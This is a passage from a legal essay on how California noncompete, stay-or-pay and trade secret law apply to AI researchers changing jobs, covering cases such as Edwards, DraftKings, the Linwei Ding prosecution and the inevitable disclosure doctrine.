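The court left open whether an employer may restrain competition when necessary to protect trade secrets. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Supreme Court Affirms Ban on Noncompetition and Nonsolicitation Agreements* (2008) told employers that such agreements should survive, which was optimistic if it meant true noncompetes. Epstein Becker Green's *California Supreme Court Expands Rights of Departing Employees* gives a narrower reading, under which an employer can probably stop a former employee from using trade secrets to win the employer's customers. But trade secret law already forbids that, and a California appeals court had already refused to bar an employee from a new job merely because the old employer's secrets might come up in it (*Whyte v. Schlage Lock*,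 2002).

### The 2024 additions

Employers kept using void noncompetes after *Edwards*, because an employee who doesn't know that a clause is void may obey it. Before 2024 this carried little risk, because an employer whose noncompete was challenged usually lost only the clause, which was already unenforceable.

Two laws that took effect on January 1, 2024 changed this. Assembly Bill 1076 wrote *Edwards* into section 16600, which now voids employee noncompetes "no matter how narrowly tailored" unless an exception applies. The section also covers contracts that the restrained person never signed, which matters if two laboratories promise not to hire each other's researchers. The laboratories might otherwise have argued that a judge should test their promise for reasonableness under *Ixchel*, as a deal between businesses.

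California's Business and Professions Code section 16600.1 makes it unlawful even to include a void noncompete in an employment contract. It also gave employers until February 14, 2024 to notify current employees, and former ones employed after January 1, 2022, individually and in writing that their noncompetes were void. A violation counts as unfair competition. Amundsen Davis' *California's New Noncompete Notice Requirement* (2024) put the fine at up to $2,500 and advised employers that the notice requirement also covered promises not to solicit customers. A fine of that size matters little to a company that spends billions of dollars on chips, unless it applies separately for each of thousands of employees.

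The private right to sue is a more serious threat to employers. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 699* (2023) added section 16600.5, under which an employer commits a civil violation by signing a void noncompete with an employee or by trying to enforce one. Current, former and prospective employees can sue for an injunction, actual damages or both, and an employee who wins also recovers attorney fees, though an employer who wins does not. If a threat of litigation delayed a researcher's move by six months, and the new job paid $4 million a year, the lost pay alone might come to $2 million.

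Section 16600.5 applies "regardless of where and when the contract was signed," and an employer may not try to enforce a void contract even if the employment was outside California. The legislature explained in the bill that remote work had spread and that employers elsewhere were increasingly trying to stop California companies from hiring. The section therefore protects people whom California companies want to hire as well as people already in California.

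### Charging people to leave

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 692* (2025) created Section 16608, which prohibits most stay-or-pay terms, the contract terms that make it expensive for workers to leave. A contract may not, because a job has ended, require the worker to pay a debt, let a lender resume collecting one, or impose a penalty, fee or cost. The law's examples include retraining fees, the cost of hiring a replacement and visa expenses. Visa expenses matter in AI because the field recruits so many people from abroad. A worker can recover actual damages or $5,000, whichever is greater, plus attorney fees.

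The ban on stay-or-pay terms in section 16608 covers contracts made from January 1, 2027. The original start date was January 1, 2026, and many guides to the law probably still give it. The governor signed an amendment changing the date on September 30, 2026, and GovBuddy's *AB 1697* (2026) reproduces its official text. The amendment took effect immediately, suspended the original version for all of 2026 and made pending claims under it moot. A laboratory whose staff sign a stay-or-pay term in December 2026 therefore avoids section 16608, although a judge might still void the term under section 16600.

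Both versions make an exception for bonuses. The 2025 version exempted only bonuses paid at the outset of employment. The amendment removed that limit, so a laboratory can also pay a retention bonus to a current employee and demand part of it back if that person quits. The repayment terms must be in a separate agreement, and the worker must have at least five business days to consult a lawyer. The employer can't charge interest, the retention period can't exceed two years, and the amount owed must shrink in proportion as the period runs. Someone who receives $4 million with a two-year retention period and quits after six months owes $3 million. The worker must also have the option of taking the money at the end of the period instead, with nothing to repay.

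A bonus like this may keep a researcher from leaving on impulse, but it won't do much to stop a determined competitor, which can add the $3 million to its offer. The amendment also exempts retention bonuses under programs funded by government grants, as long as the repayment terms comply with the grant and require no longer service than the grant does. That exemption doesn't include the two-year limit, so a laboratory with federal grant money might be able to bind its staff to repayment terms for longer than an ordinary company could.

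### While the job lasts

Section 16600 protects people who compete with an employer after leaving, but not while they still work there. In *Techno-Lite v. Emcod* (2020), a California appeals court enforced employees' promise not to compete with their employer during their employment. A researcher may interview at a rival and plan a startup in the evenings, but starting work for the rival before resigning would breach the duty of loyalty, which employees owe with or without a contract.

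An employer might try to delay a researcher's move to a competitor by making the employment last longer. A clause asking for a few weeks' paid notice is probably safe. Six months of British-style garden leave is much less certain, and no published California appellate decision appears to settle the question. The employer would argue that the researcher is still an employee on full pay. The researcher would answer that California presumes employment to be at will, meaning that either side can end it at any time, and that a job consisting entirely of not working for competitors is in effect a noncompete. The researcher has the better argument, at least if the employer provides no work.

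A fixed-term contract may be more effective. Under section 3423 of the Civil Code, a judge may stop someone who has promised services of a special or "intellectual" character from performing them for anyone else until the contract runs out. The contract must be in writing, and damages must be inadequate to make up for the loss of the services. The employer must also pay a minimum that starts at $9,000 a year, far below what AI researchers earn. The Labor Code prevents employers from enforcing such contracts for more than seven years. Film studios and record companies use these rules most often, and judges have applied them cautiously.

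A laboratory that wanted to keep its best pretraining researcher from working for rivals for three years could thus offer a three-year contract. It would have to give up the right to dismiss the researcher at will, and a judge might not accept that damages were inadequate. Still, this may be the closest thing to a noncompete that a California employer can lawfully offer. It restricts the researcher only until the term ends, and most American AI researchers have never signed a fixed-term contract.

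### Taking colleagues along

*Edwards* settled that a promise not to serve or solicit the old employer's customers is void, but it did not decide whether a promise not to recruit colleagues is also void. The lower appeals court had upheld that part of Andersen's agreement in 2006, as Oncidi (2006) noted, and Edwards did not challenge it in the California Supreme Court.

In *AMN Healthcare v. Aya Healthcare Services* (2018), another California appeals court voided such a promise. The defendants had recruited traveling nurses for a staffing company and promised not to solicit its workers for at least a year after leaving. They then moved to a competitor. The court reasoned that the promise stopped them from practicing part of their profession. That reasoning alone might not help an AI researcher, who can train models without recruiting anyone. But the court also doubted that an older decision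 allowing such promises was still good law after *Edwards*, and in 2019 federal judges in northern California applied *AMN* to people who were not recruiters.

A laboratory in San Francisco can't rely on an employee's promise not to recruit colleagues after leaving. Palantir obtained orders against recruiting in New York, but would have had a much harder time getting them from a California judge. A team lead who persuades five colleagues to come along while still employed at the laboratory still risks a suit for disloyalty. If the lead resigns first and then calls them, the employer's case is weak unless the calls involve trade secrets.

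### Buying a whole laboratory

The broadest exception to the ban applies when someone sells a business. It exists because the buyer pays partly for goodwill, the value of the company's reputation and customer relationships. Without a noncompete, the seller could open a competing business nearby and win the customers back.

California's *Business and Professions Code section 16601* allows certain business sellers and owners to agree with a buyer not to carry on a similar business in the area where the company operated, for as long as the buyer carries on a like business there. It covers anyone who sells the goodwill of a business and any owner who disposes of their entire ownership interest in one. It also covers the owners of a company that sells substantially all its assets together with its goodwill, or that sells a division or subsidiary on similar terms. Anyone who owns stock in a corporation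 counts as an owner, with no minimum holding.

Large AI companies pay much of their compensation in stock. If a buyer acquired every share of a laboratory, each researcher with even a few shares would be selling an entire ownership interest, and on a literal reading the buyer could ask all of them for noncompetes. Those noncompetes could last longer than any that Florida allows. In *Vacco Industries v. Van Den Berg* (1992), a California appeals court upheld a noncompete that was to last as long as the company did business in the area, as Epstein Becker Green's *You May Think That All Non-Compete Agreements Are Unenforceable Under California Law* explains. Van Den Berg had sold all of his shares, which were only about 3% of the stock, but he had been one of the company's principal officers and had received $500,000 for them.

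Courts refuse to apply the exception when the sale of shares is a pretext. In *Bosley Medical Group v. Abramson* (1984), a medical practice had required a doctor to buy stock on joining, promise to sell it back on leaving, and sign a noncompete. A California appeals court called the arrangement a sham and voided the noncompete because the practice had used the share sale to get around section 16600. The sale price must also include fair value for the seller's share of the goodwill, according to Sheppard Mullin (2012).

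These decisions rule out the obvious scheme of giving every new researcher a token share, then buying it back on departure in exchange for a noncompete. They also cast doubt on noncompetes tied to tender offers, in which AI companies let staff sell some of their stock to investors, because an employee who keeps the rest has not disposed of all their shares. A genuine purchase of a whole laboratory for several hundred billion dollars would clearly not be a sham, but a researcher with a very small holding might still argue that the noncompete was a restraint on an employee and had nothing to do with goodwill. That argument gets stronger as the holding gets smaller. A chief scientist who receives $300 million would almost certainly lose it, while the outcome for an engineer who receives $200,000 is hard to predict.

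The buyer also has to draft the promise carefully. In *Strategix v. Infocrossing West* (2006), a California appeals court held that a buyer could bar the seller from soliciting the acquired business's employees and customers, but not the buyer's other employees and customers. A noncompete is also harder to enforce against a seller who stays on as an employee, as nearly every researcher in an acquired laboratory would. In *Fillpoint v. Maas* (2012), the seller, Maas, had signed one noncompete that ran from the sale and another, in an employment agreement, that ran from the end of his job. The first had expired by the time he left, and the court voided the second because it restrained him as an employee.

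Proskauer's *California Court of Appeal Publishes Opinion Upholding Customer Non-Solicitation Covenant* describes a decision more favorable to buyers, *Blue Mountain Enterprises v. Owen* (2022). Owen had transferred his interest in several companies to a joint venture and become its chief executive. The court enforced his promise not to solicit customers after that job ended, and the promise was in a separate agreement signed at the time of the sale. A buyer that wanted to keep a laboratory's staff away from rivals would be safest with a noncompete in the purchase agreement itself, running for a set number of years from closing.

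The exception can't make anyone sign. A researcher may refuse, and the buyer must then decide whether to go ahead without the promise, offer more money or walk away. It also depends on the researcher actually selling. A government that bought all the shares of a laboratory could ask for the same noncompetes as a private buyer. If it took 5% or even 51% by having the company issue new shares, it would buy nothing from the researchers and could not use the exception at all. (Whether section 16600 binds the federal government in the first place is a separate question.)

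### When another state's court decides

Judges in California seldom let an employer avoid the ban by writing another state's law into the contract. In February 2026 a federal court in California applied California law and held the noncompete of Envista Holdings' former chief executive void, even though the contract chose Delaware law, Bloomberg Law reported. That August a California appeals court disregarded a New Jersey clause in a dispute over closet-business franchisees, according to Lathrop GPM's *California Court of Appeal Holds Post-Term Noncompete Unenforceable Under California Law*. The outcome is much less predictable if a court outside California hears the case.

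Michael Hermalyn, a senior executive at the sports betting company DraftKings, lived in New Jersey and had signed a one-year noncompete. His contract specified the law of Massachusetts, where DraftKings has its headquarters. On February 1, 2024, he resigned to join Fanatics, a rival in California, and asked a California court to declare the noncompete unenforceable. WilmerHale's *Beating the Odds* (2024) recounts that DraftKings then sued in federal court in Massachusetts, where Judge Julia Kobick applied Massachusetts law and enforced the noncompete.

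The First Circuit, the federal appeals court for that region, upheld the order in September 2024. Massachusetts courts follow a choice-of-law clause unless, among other things, another state has a materially greater interest in the dispute. Hermalyn's argument for California rested mostly on a new job and a move there. Clark Hill's *DraftKings Case Shows Limitations of California's Noncompete Ban* notes that Hermalyn had never worked for DraftKings from California. That matters because in 2018 the highest court of Massachusetts applied California law to an employee who had lived and worked in California, despite a clause choosing Massachusetts law. Hermalyn also asked the First Circuit to at least exclude California from the order. According to Greenberg Traurig's *First Circuit Denies Extraterritorial Effect of California Noncompete Law* (2024), the court refused because this would have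 defeated the purpose of the noncompete.

A 2026 ruling in North Carolina reached the opposite result. BioSkryb, a biotechnology company in that state, had sued its co-founder Jason West, who had started a competing business. In contracts that specified California law, West had promised not to solicit employees or customers for one year. He countersued under section 16600.5, arguing that the lawsuit was an illegal attempt to enforce void promises. BioSkryb later dropped its claims, but West's remained.

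On June 8 Judge Adam Conrad ruled for West on liability and left damages for later. BioSkryb admitted that the promises were void under California law, so the case depended on whether that law applied. Conrad found enough connection to California because, as Seyfarth's *Liability Knows No Borders* (2026) reports, one founder lived there, the board met there and West had traveled there at least 25 times for the job. Conrad also held that the legislature had clearly meant section 16600.5 to apply outside the state.

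Seyfarth, a law firm that advises employers, reads the case as a warning to companies nationwide. That reading is fair for companies whose contracts choose California law, which probably include many San Francisco laboratories with offices in New York or Seattle. But the decision can be reconciled with *DraftKings*, because each court applied the law chosen in the contract, which was California law when West won and Massachusetts law when Hermalyn lost. Neither case establishes that section 16600.5 can override another state's law in that state's own courts when the contract chose that law, and *DraftKings* suggests that it often can't.

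The conflict would be sharpest with Florida. If a pretraining researcher in Miami signed a four-year noncompete under the CHOICE Act and then accepted a job in San Francisco, a Florida judge would have to grant the old employer's application for an injunction. Under California law, the same application would be a civil violation for which the researcher could sue. Each side would have reason to file first in the state whose law favored it. In *Advanced Bionics v. Medtronic* (2002), the California Supreme Court refused to let a California judge stop a parallel noncompete suit in Minnesota, so both cases could proceed at the same time and produce contradictory orders.

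Section 925 of the Labor Code gives stronger protection to people who already live and work in California. An employer may not require them, as a condition of employment, to take California disputes outside the state or to give up the protection of California law. The employee can void such a clause and have the case heard in California, and the court may award the employee attorney fees. The section covers contracts made or changed since 2017.

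The California Labor Code's restriction on out-of-state forum and choice-of-law clauses does not apply to an employee whose own lawyer helped negotiate which court or which state's law would govern. The legislature presumably assumed that such employees could protect their own interests. In *NuVasive v. Miles* (2018), a Delaware judge relied on this exception to uphold the choice of Delaware law for a California executive's noncompete. Few employees are as likely to bring a lawyer to a job negotiation as a leading AI researcher with an offer worth tens of millions of dollars. If that lawyer negotiates the pay but accepts a clause choosing Delaware law, the researcher may end up with less protection than a junior colleague who signed the standard contract without a lawyer.

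## What counts as a trade secret in AI research

A San Francisco laboratory can't enforce an ordinary noncompete, but it can still sue a former researcher for misappropriating its trade secrets. To win, it has to show that what the researcher remembers is a trade secret and that the researcher did something unlawful with it. Both are harder to show for a training recipe than for a customer list.

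### The federal and state definitions

The Defend Trade Secrets Act (DTSA) uses the definition of a trade secret in section 1839 of title 18 of the US Code. The definition covers any type of business, scientific, technical or engineering information, "whether tangible or intangible." The owner must take reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and the information must have independent economic value, actual or potential, because others who could profit from it don't generally know it and can't readily discover it by proper means.

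Until 2016, whether information counted as a trade secret under the statute depended partly on whether "the public" knew it. The Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2024) notes that this wording, on its face, could have protected information that everyone in an industry already had. Under the current wording, no AI laboratory can claim the basic technique of splitting a training run across ten thousand chips as its secret, because many engineers at rival companies know how to do it, even though hardly anyone in the general public does.

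California's definition, in section 3426.1 of the Civil Code, is nearly the same but leaves out "readily ascertainable." A laboratory suing under California law therefore doesn't have to prove that the information was hard for rivals to work out, although the researcher can still argue in defense that it was easy. New York is the only state without a trade secret statute, according to *The Part for the Whole in Trade Secret Law* (Graves, 2025). Judges there use an older definition, which covers information in continuous use in a business.

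### Acquisition, disclosure and use

Under both federal and California law, a person can misappropriate a trade secret by acquiring, disclosing or using it. Acquiring a secret is misappropriation if the person knows, or has reason to know, that someone obtained it by improper means, such as theft, bribery or breach of a duty of secrecy. Disclosing or using a secret without the owner's consent is misappropriation if the person obtained it improperly or had reason to know that it came with a duty to keep it confidential.

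A pretraining researcher who learned a recipe at work acquired it properly, and remembering it afterwards is neither disclosure nor use. The researcher misappropriates the recipe by explaining it to a new colleague or training a model with it. The colleague may also be liable if they had reason to know where the recipe came from. A warning letter from the former employer to the new one can provide that reason.

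The California case *Silvaco v. Intel* (2010) shows that a company can possess a product made with a stolen secret without misappropriating the secret. Silvaco, which made software for designing circuits, had won an injunction against a competitor over its source code, the version of a program that people write and read. It then sued Intel for using the competitor's software. Intel had only the compiled version, which a computer can run but which doesn't reveal the source code. Sunstein's *Overzealous Trade Secret Plaintiff Gets His Just Desserts* explains that the court compared Intel's position to that of a customer who eats a pie made from a stolen recipe. The baker who stole the recipe may be liable, but the customer has not learned it by eating the pie.

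A business that pays to use a chatbot is in much the same position as Intel, even if the chatbot's developer trained it with a stolen recipe. But knowingly receiving a copy of a rival's unreleased weights is misappropriation, because the weights are valuable and secret in their own right, even though nobody can read the recipe in them.

### From model weights to research taste

The weights of a model that a company runs only on its own servers are the clearest trade secret in AI. They are expensive to produce, customers see only the model's answers, and the company normally limits which employees can copy them. If the company publishes the weights, they are no longer a trade secret, but it can still keep secret how it trained the model.

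Private source code, apart from any open-source components, is almost as clearly a trade secret. The owner must show that it took reasonable measures to keep the code secret, which may not be difficult at the start of a case. Greenberg Traurig's *Trade Secrets Year in Review 2025* describes a decision in which the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia, the Carolinas and neighboring states, let a claim over software code proceed because the owner alleged that its employees had signed confidentiality agreements. At trial, a laboratory that had let every contractor browse its code would need more than signed agreements.

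A data mixture can be a trade secret even if every dataset in it is public. Courts protect combinations of known elements when the combination itself is unknown and gives its owner an advantage. A laboratory's trade secret would cover the exact proportions and order of the training data, but not the fact that the laboratory uses a well-known collection of web pages.

The law is less clear when a researcher remembers only part of such a combination. In *Caudill Seed v. Jarrow Formulas* (2022), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court based in Ohio, wrote that a defendant need not acquire "each atom of a combination trade secret" to misappropriate it. Graves, who practices and teaches trade secret law, worries that employers will quote this against people who use scraps of information that were never secret. Neither *Caudill Seed* nor the Colorado decision that Graves also criticizes went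 that far. Graves has the better reading of the statutes, which define misappropriation as something done to a trade secret and do not mention harmless pieces of one. But a fragment may itself be a trade secret. If a rival could rebuild most of a recipe from two remembered numbers, those numbers are probably valuable enough to qualify.

Hyperparameters, the settings that people choose for a training run, vary more in how well they qualify as trade secrets. Researchers have published so many learning rates and batch sizes (the amount of data a model processes before each adjustment) that an ordinary value is not secret. A rule for choosing the learning rate of a trillion-parameter model is a much stronger candidate, especially if a laboratory spent millions of dollars on the experiments behind it. Even then, a rival might argue that it could have found the rule by running its own tests, and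 this argument gets stronger as experiments get cheaper.

Knowledge that an approach fails can also qualify. The official comment on the Uniform Trade Secrets Act gives the example of long and expensive research proving that a process will not work. New York's older definition is less favorable because it requires continuous use, and a business does not continuously use an idea it has abandoned, though an employer there can sue under the federal act. A detailed record of two hundred failed runs is therefore probably a secret in most of the country. But if an employer could fully enforce that right, a researcher would have to let new colleagues spend a month on something the researcher knew was hopeless, or perhaps even help them with it. A judge may well be reluctant to order that when the researcher knows little more than that the approach was tried and didn't help.

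Research taste, the sense of which experiments are worth running, is a general skill. A laboratory may have paid for the years in which someone developed it, but can't state it as a piece of information or separate it from the person. According to the Ninth Circuit, the DTSA requires an owner to distinguish its secret from both general knowledge in the trade and the special knowledge of people skilled in it. The second distinction protects researchers in particular, because knowledge can be rare, and worth several million dollars a year in salary, without belonging to a former employer.

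### Publication, independent discovery and age

Publication ends a secret, even if the owner didn't consider the consequences. In *Sysco Machinery Corporation v. DCS USA Corporation* (2025), a company had registered at least 23 technical drawings with the US Copyright Office, apparently without redacting them. The office must generally let the public inspect such documents, so the Fourth Circuit concluded that any secrets in them were "extinguished." A research paper has the same effect on whatever it discloses. AI papers often describe a method but omit the data and exact settings, which can stay secret.

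A laboratory can also lose a secret through no fault of its own. Under the federal statute, independent derivation and reverse engineering are not improper means. A rival that discovers the same recipe by itself may use it, and if the rival publishes it, the recipe is no longer secret. Independent discovery probably happens fairly often in AI, since several companies are working on the same problems with similar hardware.

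Reverse engineering is more complicated when outsiders can reach a model only through the internet. A rival can send it millions of questions and train its own model on the answers, which is known as distillation. The rival would call this lawful study of a product on the market. The developer would cite terms of service that forbid it, and perhaps *Compulife v. Newman* (2020). There, another federal appeals court held that using a bot to copy a large part of an insurance database could be improper, even though anyone could look up individual quotes for free. This dispute does not arise when a departing researcher remembers how the developer trained the model.

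Age weakens a claim more gradually. A recipe two model generations old may still be unknown to outsiders, but it loses legal protection once it has no value to anyone. Under the Uniform Act, a judge must end an injunction on request once the secret no longer exists, but may extend it long enough to remove any head start gained by misappropriation. The owner can still seek damages for misuse that took place while the recipe still had value. Under the DTSA, it has three years to sue from when it discovered the misappropriation or should have discovered it, which may be longer than the recipe was useful.

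### Identifying the secret

An employer that takes a former researcher to court over trade secrets has to identify the secret. Telling the judge that the researcher "knows how we train models" is not enough. Courts disagree about how soon the employer must identify it.

Section 2019.210 of California's Code of Civil Procedure requires a company suing over a trade secret to identify the secret with "reasonable particularity" before starting discovery on it, the stage at which each side can demand documents and testimony from the other. Otherwise, a laboratory could look through a rival's training records first and then describe its own secret to match what it found. This is a real risk in AI because two companies' methods are bound to overlap.

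The DTSA has no such provision. *9th Circuit Ruling Offers Guidance on Timing of Trade Secrets Disclosures* (Demers, Nemec and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Ninth Circuit dealt with this in *Quintara Biosciences v. Ruifeng Biztech*. Quintara, a DNA-sequencing company, had sued a former business partner over eleven alleged secrets. The trial judge, William Alsup, looked to the California rule and struck out all but two because Quintara had not described the others well enough. Quintara dropped one of the two, and a jury rejected the other. On August 12, 2025, the Ninth Circuit held that Alsup was wrong to strike out the others, because whether an owner has described its secret sufficiently is a question of fact under the DTSA. A judge should normally leave that question for summary judgment (a ruling on the evidence before trial) or trial.

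A month earlier, the Fourth Circuit had applied a stricter standard in *Sysco*. The company, which makes die-cutting machines, had defined its secrets so broadly that they seemed to include nearly its whole business. Judge Wilkinson held that the complaint itself must describe the secrets clearly enough for the defendant to know what it is accused of taking and for the court to judge whether the information could be secret and valuable. The court upheld the dismissal of the case, which came before discovery. It also found that Sysco had not explained how the defendant, a distributor, had acquired, disclosed or used any secret.

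DLA Piper's *Federal courts split on trade secret identification requirements under the DTSA* (2026) treats the two decisions as a conflict that Congress or the Supreme Court may need to resolve. The conflict is narrower than that suggests, because *Sysco* concerned what a complaint must contain and *Quintara* concerned a judge's power to throw out secrets during discovery. A complaint as vague as Sysco's might fail in California too. Still, a San Francisco laboratory has a reason to sue in federal court under the DTSA alone, since adding a California claim triggers the early identification rule. The later deadline is worse for the researcher, who can't easily avoid using the old employer's claimed secrets without knowing which parts of a recipe they cover.

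### Proving use in a trained model

Suppose the laboratory has described its recipe in detail, under seal, and the researcher's new employer releases a strong model nine months after hiring the researcher. The law on what counts as use favors the laboratory. Under what Graves calls the modification rule, a defendant who uses a secret while developing a product is liable even if the finished product is different. In a 1996 Illinois case about a specialized oven, the judge rejected the defendants' argument that they had used different components, because they might never have developed their oven without the secret. Similar reasoning would apply to a rival that started from a stolen recipe and then changed half the settings.

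A finished model is poor evidence of how it was developed. Its weights don't show the training recipe, and different recipes can produce models of similar ability. An expert who examined the model might be able to estimate its size or identify some of its training data, but could not tell who had proposed the learning schedule or why.

The best proof would be in the rival's own records. AI engineers tend to log their training runs, so there may be a configuration file with an oddly specific number, or a message explaining where the number came from. A team that went straight to an unusual setting without trying alternatives would also have to explain how it chose that setting. But the laboratory can see those records only through discovery, so its complaint must first survive on what the laboratory knows from outside.

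Fast copying can help fill that gap. In *Caudill Seed*, a scientist had taken compressed files to a new employer, which then made a similar product with what Graves calls "eyebrow-raising speed." Speed is weaker evidence in AI, where competitors often match each other's models within months without anyone changing jobs.

Occasionally the evidence comes to light by accident. Valeo, a French maker of car parts, sued the chipmaker NVIDIA after an engineer who had left Valeo for NVIDIA shared a screen on a video call and Valeo's staff recognized their own code. In *Valeo Schalter und Sensoren GmbH*, NVIDIA still argued that the engineer's conduct could not be attributed to the company. A laboratory that wants to stop a rival's training run, and not just collect damages from one researcher, has to be ready for the same argument.

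### The crimes and the Ding case

Civil suits such as Apple's against OpenAI can lead to damages or an injunction, though the DTSA limits injunctions that would keep someone from taking a job. Two federal crimes can lead to prison. One is theft of trade secrets under Section 1832, which carries up to ten years for each count. Prosecutors must prove that the defendant knowingly took, copied, communicated or received a secret, meant it to economically benefit someone other than its owner, and intended or knew that this would injure the owner.

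Section 1831 covers economic espionage and carries a maximum penalty of fifteen years in prison and a $5 million fine. The defendant must intend or know that the offense will benefit a foreign government or an organization or agent working for one. The benefit can be strategic instead of economic, and prosecutors don't have to show intent to injure the owner. Sections 1831 and 1832 both also punish attempts, conspiracies and the possession of a secret by someone who knows it was stolen. A researcher who merely remembers what an employer taught them is not guilty of criminal possession.

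The Justice Department has argued that prosecutors can charge an employee who took a trade secret only by memorizing it, if the employee's conduct also meets the other elements of the offense. According to the Congressional Research Service, the department accepts that the law doesn't reach people who use lawfully developed knowledge and skill, and it suggests that companies without evidence of theft may do better to pursue civil remedies. The statute's wording also complicates such a prosecution, because neither section lists "use" among the forbidden acts. Telling a new employer the secret would clearly count as communicating it, but using it in one's own work without telling anyone is harder to fit under the listed acts.

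San Jose Inside's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* reports that Linwei Ding, a software engineer Google hired in 2019, uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. The material covered Google's AI chips, the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer, and a custom network card. While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company, founded another, and told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. He downloaded the files to his own computer less than two weeks before resigning in December 2023.

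On January 29, 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions on August 20. He found too little evidence that Ding "knew or intended" during the upload period to benefit the Chinese government, according to the order quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. Ding applied to a government-backed talent program in China only in late 2023, months after the uploads ended.

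The seven theft convictions stood. On September 1 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than twelve months in prison, two years of supervised release and more than $189,000 in restitution. The prison term was far below the ten-year maximum, but NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that it exceeded the standard range of zero to six months, which Chhabria thought did not fully reflect how serious the conduct was. The theft counts did not depend on Ding having built anything with the files, since section 1832 requires an intended benefit, not an actual one. Without the uploads as evidence, a prosecutor would have had to prove the same intent from conversations and later work.

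### Reports to officials and lawyers

Section 1833(b) gives researchers immunity from criminal and civil liability under every federal and state trade secret law if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The violation doesn't have to be a crime. The immunity also covers disclosing secrets in documents filed under seal in court, and someone who sues over retaliation for such a report may use the secret in that case. Contractors and consultants have the same protection as employees.

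The whistleblower immunity in the Defend Trade Secrets Act doesn't cover a researcher who believes a model is dangerous but has no reason to think anyone has broken the law, or one who goes to a journalist or posts the evidence online. It gives no protection for breaking into files the researcher had no right to open. The provision mentions liability only under trade secret law, so an employer might still try to sue for breach of a nondisclosure agreement.

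The immunity may not end a lawsuit quickly, either. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an employee took company documents and gave them to his lawyer. A federal judge in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the employer's claim because the employee had to establish the facts behind the immunity and had not yet done so. A researcher who gives company documents to a lawyer is safer handing over only what the lawyer needs to assess the suspected violation.

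Employers must mention the immunity in any contract that governs confidential information, or refer there to a policy that explains how to report suspected violations. An employer can still sue an employee it did not notify, but it can't recover extra damages or attorney fees from that employee under the DTSA.

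## The inevitable disclosure doctrine

A researcher does not misappropriate a training recipe just by remembering it, and an employer that waits for proof of use may not get it until a rival has trained a model with the recipe. The DTSA and the Uniform Trade Secrets Act let the employer go to court sooner by allowing injunctions against threatened misappropriation. The inevitable disclosure doctrine takes this idea furthest. In the states that fully accept it, a judge can restrict an employee's new job because the employee could not avoid using the old employer's secrets there, even if the employee never signed a noncompete and took nothing.

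### Ordinary threats and inevitable disclosure

Judges normally look for a threat in what the employee has said or done. Dogan and Slater quote a federal court in Washington State that required a threat "manifested by words or conduct". They add that courts rarely find a threat unless the employee has taken files, shown an intention to misuse secrets or otherwise acted in bad faith. A court would probably find one if the pretraining researcher texted a friend that the new team could rerun the old recipe, or copied configuration files the night before resigning. Knowing the recipe and taking a similar job would not be enough, because courts assume that people can work for a competitor and still keep a promise of secrecy.

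Under the inevitable disclosure doctrine, the employer can rely on a comparison of the two jobs instead of such words or conduct. It argues that the employee will draw on its secrets in the new job, perhaps without noticing. Because its case depends entirely on the claim that nobody could do the new job without using the secrets, it asks the judge to restrict the job itself.

### Glucose, film and space suits

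The doctrine's reasoning is much older than its name. In *Harrison v. Glucose Sugar Refining Co.* (1902), the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, considered the case of Lee Harrison, a glucose maker's former employee whom a rival had hired. Harrison denied that he would use the company's secrets. *The historical development of the inevitable disclosure doctrine* (Halligan, 2026) quotes the court's answer that he "could not well do otherwise", since the rival had hired him for that purpose.

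The New York Appellate Division took a similar view in *Eastman Kodak Co. v. Powers Film Products, Inc.* (1919). Harry Warren knew Kodak's secret processes and formulas, and Powers wanted to employ him. According to the lead opinion, a lower court had forbidden him to hand over the secrets but had dropped a ban on taking the job. The appeals court thought an order about secrets alone would probably not work, so it restricted the job too. But Warren had signed a two-year noncompete covering the whole country except Alaska, though the dissenting judge would have refused to enforce the agreement. The court was using the inevitability argument to support a promise Warren had made, which is a much smaller step than restricting someone who made no such promise.

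Donald Wohlgemuth had made no such promise. A chemist, he had risen to manage the space-suit department at B.F. Goodrich, which had worked on pressure suits since 1934. In November 1962 he accepted a job at International Latex, which had entered the field about fourteen years after Goodrich and had recently underbid it to win the contract for the Apollo moon program's suits. Latex was probably less than fourteen years behind in the technology by then, since it had won that contract. Halligan puts the technology gap at fourteen years, but the court's opinion gives that figure only for Latex's later start.

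Time's *Business Ethics: The Doctrine of Secrecy* reported from the trial that Latex had raised Wohlgemuth's salary from $10,600 to $13,700. Goodrich conceded that Wohlgemuth had taken no written information, but its witnesses said he had a prodigious memory. Latex sent an employee into court wearing a space suit of its own design to show that it did not need Goodrich's secrets.

Wohlgemuth's own remarks hurt him the most. When a colleague brought up loyalty, he replied that "loyalty and ethics had their price" and that Latex was paying it. Asked whether he could do the new job without using Goodrich's information, he said that once he joined Latex he would expect to use everything he knew for its benefit.

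Goodrich sought a permanent order barring Wohlgemuth from space-suit work for anyone else. The trial judge refused to issue any injunction. The Ohio Court of Appeals, in *B. F. Goodrich Co. v. Wohlgemuth* (1963), granted one that protected Goodrich's trade secrets but left Wohlgemuth free to join Latex. The court found no evidence that he had revealed anything, but it did find a "substantial threat of disclosure" in his remarks and the circumstances of his hiring. It held that it could act before any harm occurred and without a noncompete. It also wrote that he had the right to work for a competitor and to use his experience there, along with any knowledge that was not a trade secret.

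Halligan dates the modern era of the doctrine from this decision. That seems right for the principle that a court can act before a secret is disclosed, but the evidence included the employee's own words, and the court issued an ordinary order that barred him from using or disclosing the secrets, not from taking the job. A pretraining researcher in Wohlgemuth's position could start work at the rival immediately but would be in contempt of court for using the former employer's training recipe there.

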